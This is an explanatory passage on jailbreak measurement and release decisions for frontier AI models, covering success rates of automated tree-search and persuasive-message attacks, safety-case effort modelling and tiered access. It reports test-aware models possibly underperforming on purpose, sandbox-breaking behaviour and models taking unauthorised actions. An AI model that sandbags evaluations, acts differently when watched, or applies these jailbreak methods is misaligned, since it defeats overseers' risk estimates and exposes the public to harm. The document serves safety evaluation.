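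Within days of the launch, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the controls to a jailbreak technique. When the models returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover attacks adapted to the classifier.

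### What a cheap automated attacker achieved

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the outside study cited earlier for its success rates per attempt, gives some idea of what attackers can do without expert help. It first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and has since added Fable 5.1. The attacker was an open-weight language model without safety training, running on local hardware. It pursued 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories using only the targets' replies.

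Two of the attacks covered every request on all three models. The first is a tree search, which tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. The second uses a single persuasive message, such as one that says the request comes from a professional. Each request got one tree search, which counts as one attempt, so the tree search's rate per attempt is also its rate per goal.

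| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, only when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive message, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasive message, only when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Attempts that got any reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to break, but in the tree search this was largely because it often returned empty replies. An empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, so attack success rates across all requests matter more for estimating harm. The rates for answered requests suggest what could happen if the developer made the model less cautious. The newest model was also the easiest to break with a single persuasive message, which needs fewer resources than a tree search.

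The attacker rarely needed much persistence. On both Fable models, just over half of the successful tree searches did so at the first step. Simple disguises (encoding the request, splitting it up or adding a standard role-play) did badly by comparison, succeeding in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

An overall rate can hide differences that matter more for harm, because which model is riskier depends on what its attackers want. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about exploiting software flaws, where both Fable models were at or near zero. On psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 45.6% of attempts.

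Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's answers by hand. About a fifth of them began with an objection to the request but went on to provide the harmful content anyway, for example as a list of tactics to recognise. A judge who read only the opening would have missed these. The study didn't test whether the answers would have helped someone cause harm.

Franco warns that at millions of interactions a day, such success rates would regularly produce harmful answers. The rates apply only to deliberate attacks, so the number of harmful answers depends on how many interactions are attacks. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that many products use. But the study may have missed some successful attacks, because judges checked only the answers that an automatic scorer had flagged. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain than the others because the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from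 a newer attacking model.

### From red-team effort to a decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of risk, which a success rate doesn't provide. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one way to produce that estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer asks a red team to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. An uplift model then estimates how many would-be attackers the required effort would deter and how much risk remains. The developer repeats the estimate after release and responds if the risk rises.

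An invented calculation shows why effort can be more informative than success. Suppose the number of hours attackers will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$. The share willing to spend at least $T$ hours is then

$$e^{-T/m}$$

If the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, 61% would keep going long enough to break a defense that takes five hours, but only 0.7% would do so for one that takes 50 hours. A red team that eventually breaks both would report a 100% success rate for each.

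The weak point is the assumption about how long attackers will keep trying. If they will spend 20 hours on average instead of 10, the share who get past the 50-hour barrier rises about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8.2%. No red-team exercise can measure how patient real criminals are. A published jailbreak could also cut the effort from 50 hours to a few minutes, so the safety case has to continue after release.

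Developers already consider who the attacker might be when deciding how to release a model. For example, Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

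According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers block Fable 5.2 from most biology research and from high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits. Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests instead, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity ones. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak for cyberattacks than the earlier Fable models. This arrangement can still reduce risk if a less capable model gives attackers less useful help, but confirming that would require testing the two models together.

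Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, the change let researchers do more legitimate work without making misuse easier. An attack success rate doesn't measure this benefit, so the company also needs to know how often its filters block legitimate requests when deciding how strict they should be.

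OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next version, covers the model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the safeguards against them. According to passages in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the safeguards must deal with both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions during legitimate work. The second threat can arise without anyone controlling the input.

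The card also reports that attack tests influenced how OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Only a small group of approved users can access a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. On its hosted services, OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts, and is more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk.

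The number of attempts also matters to these decisions. On the prompt injection benchmark that Schneier describes, attackers who targeted Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. A developer who expects the attacker to place one instruction on one web page might use the one-attempt rate, but an attacker who runs many pages gets many attempts.

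Some attackers don't need harmful answers from a model to make use of its abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes people who train their own model on another company's outputs. Their model may learn skills useful for cyberattacks from thousands of harmless coding answers, without learning the original's safeguards. OpenAI considers the original model's private reasoning especially valuable for such training. In an adaptive test, automated attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The result covers only one way of copying a model's abilities, because attackers can still train on ordinary answers.

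### When a model recognises the test

All of these estimates depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as it would in use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

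A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse more often than usual, which would make the estimated share of successful attackers too low. It may also do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which would make the model look less useful to criminals than it is. Mowshowitz suspects that deliberate underperformance explains some of GPT-6.2 Astra's weak results in biology, but the evidence is indirect, and the model may simply be weaker at biology.

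A model might also produce a harmful answer because it infers that the situation is unreal. Wang and colleagues give the example of testers who threaten a model's family or its access to computing power. The model may treat this as an exercise and comply, so the same attack might fail in a believable setting. Attacks found under full input control could be especially prone to this problem, since they don't have to resemble a normal conversation. But a user who sends the same strange message to the released product may get the same answer, which would cause real harm regardless of what the model inferred.
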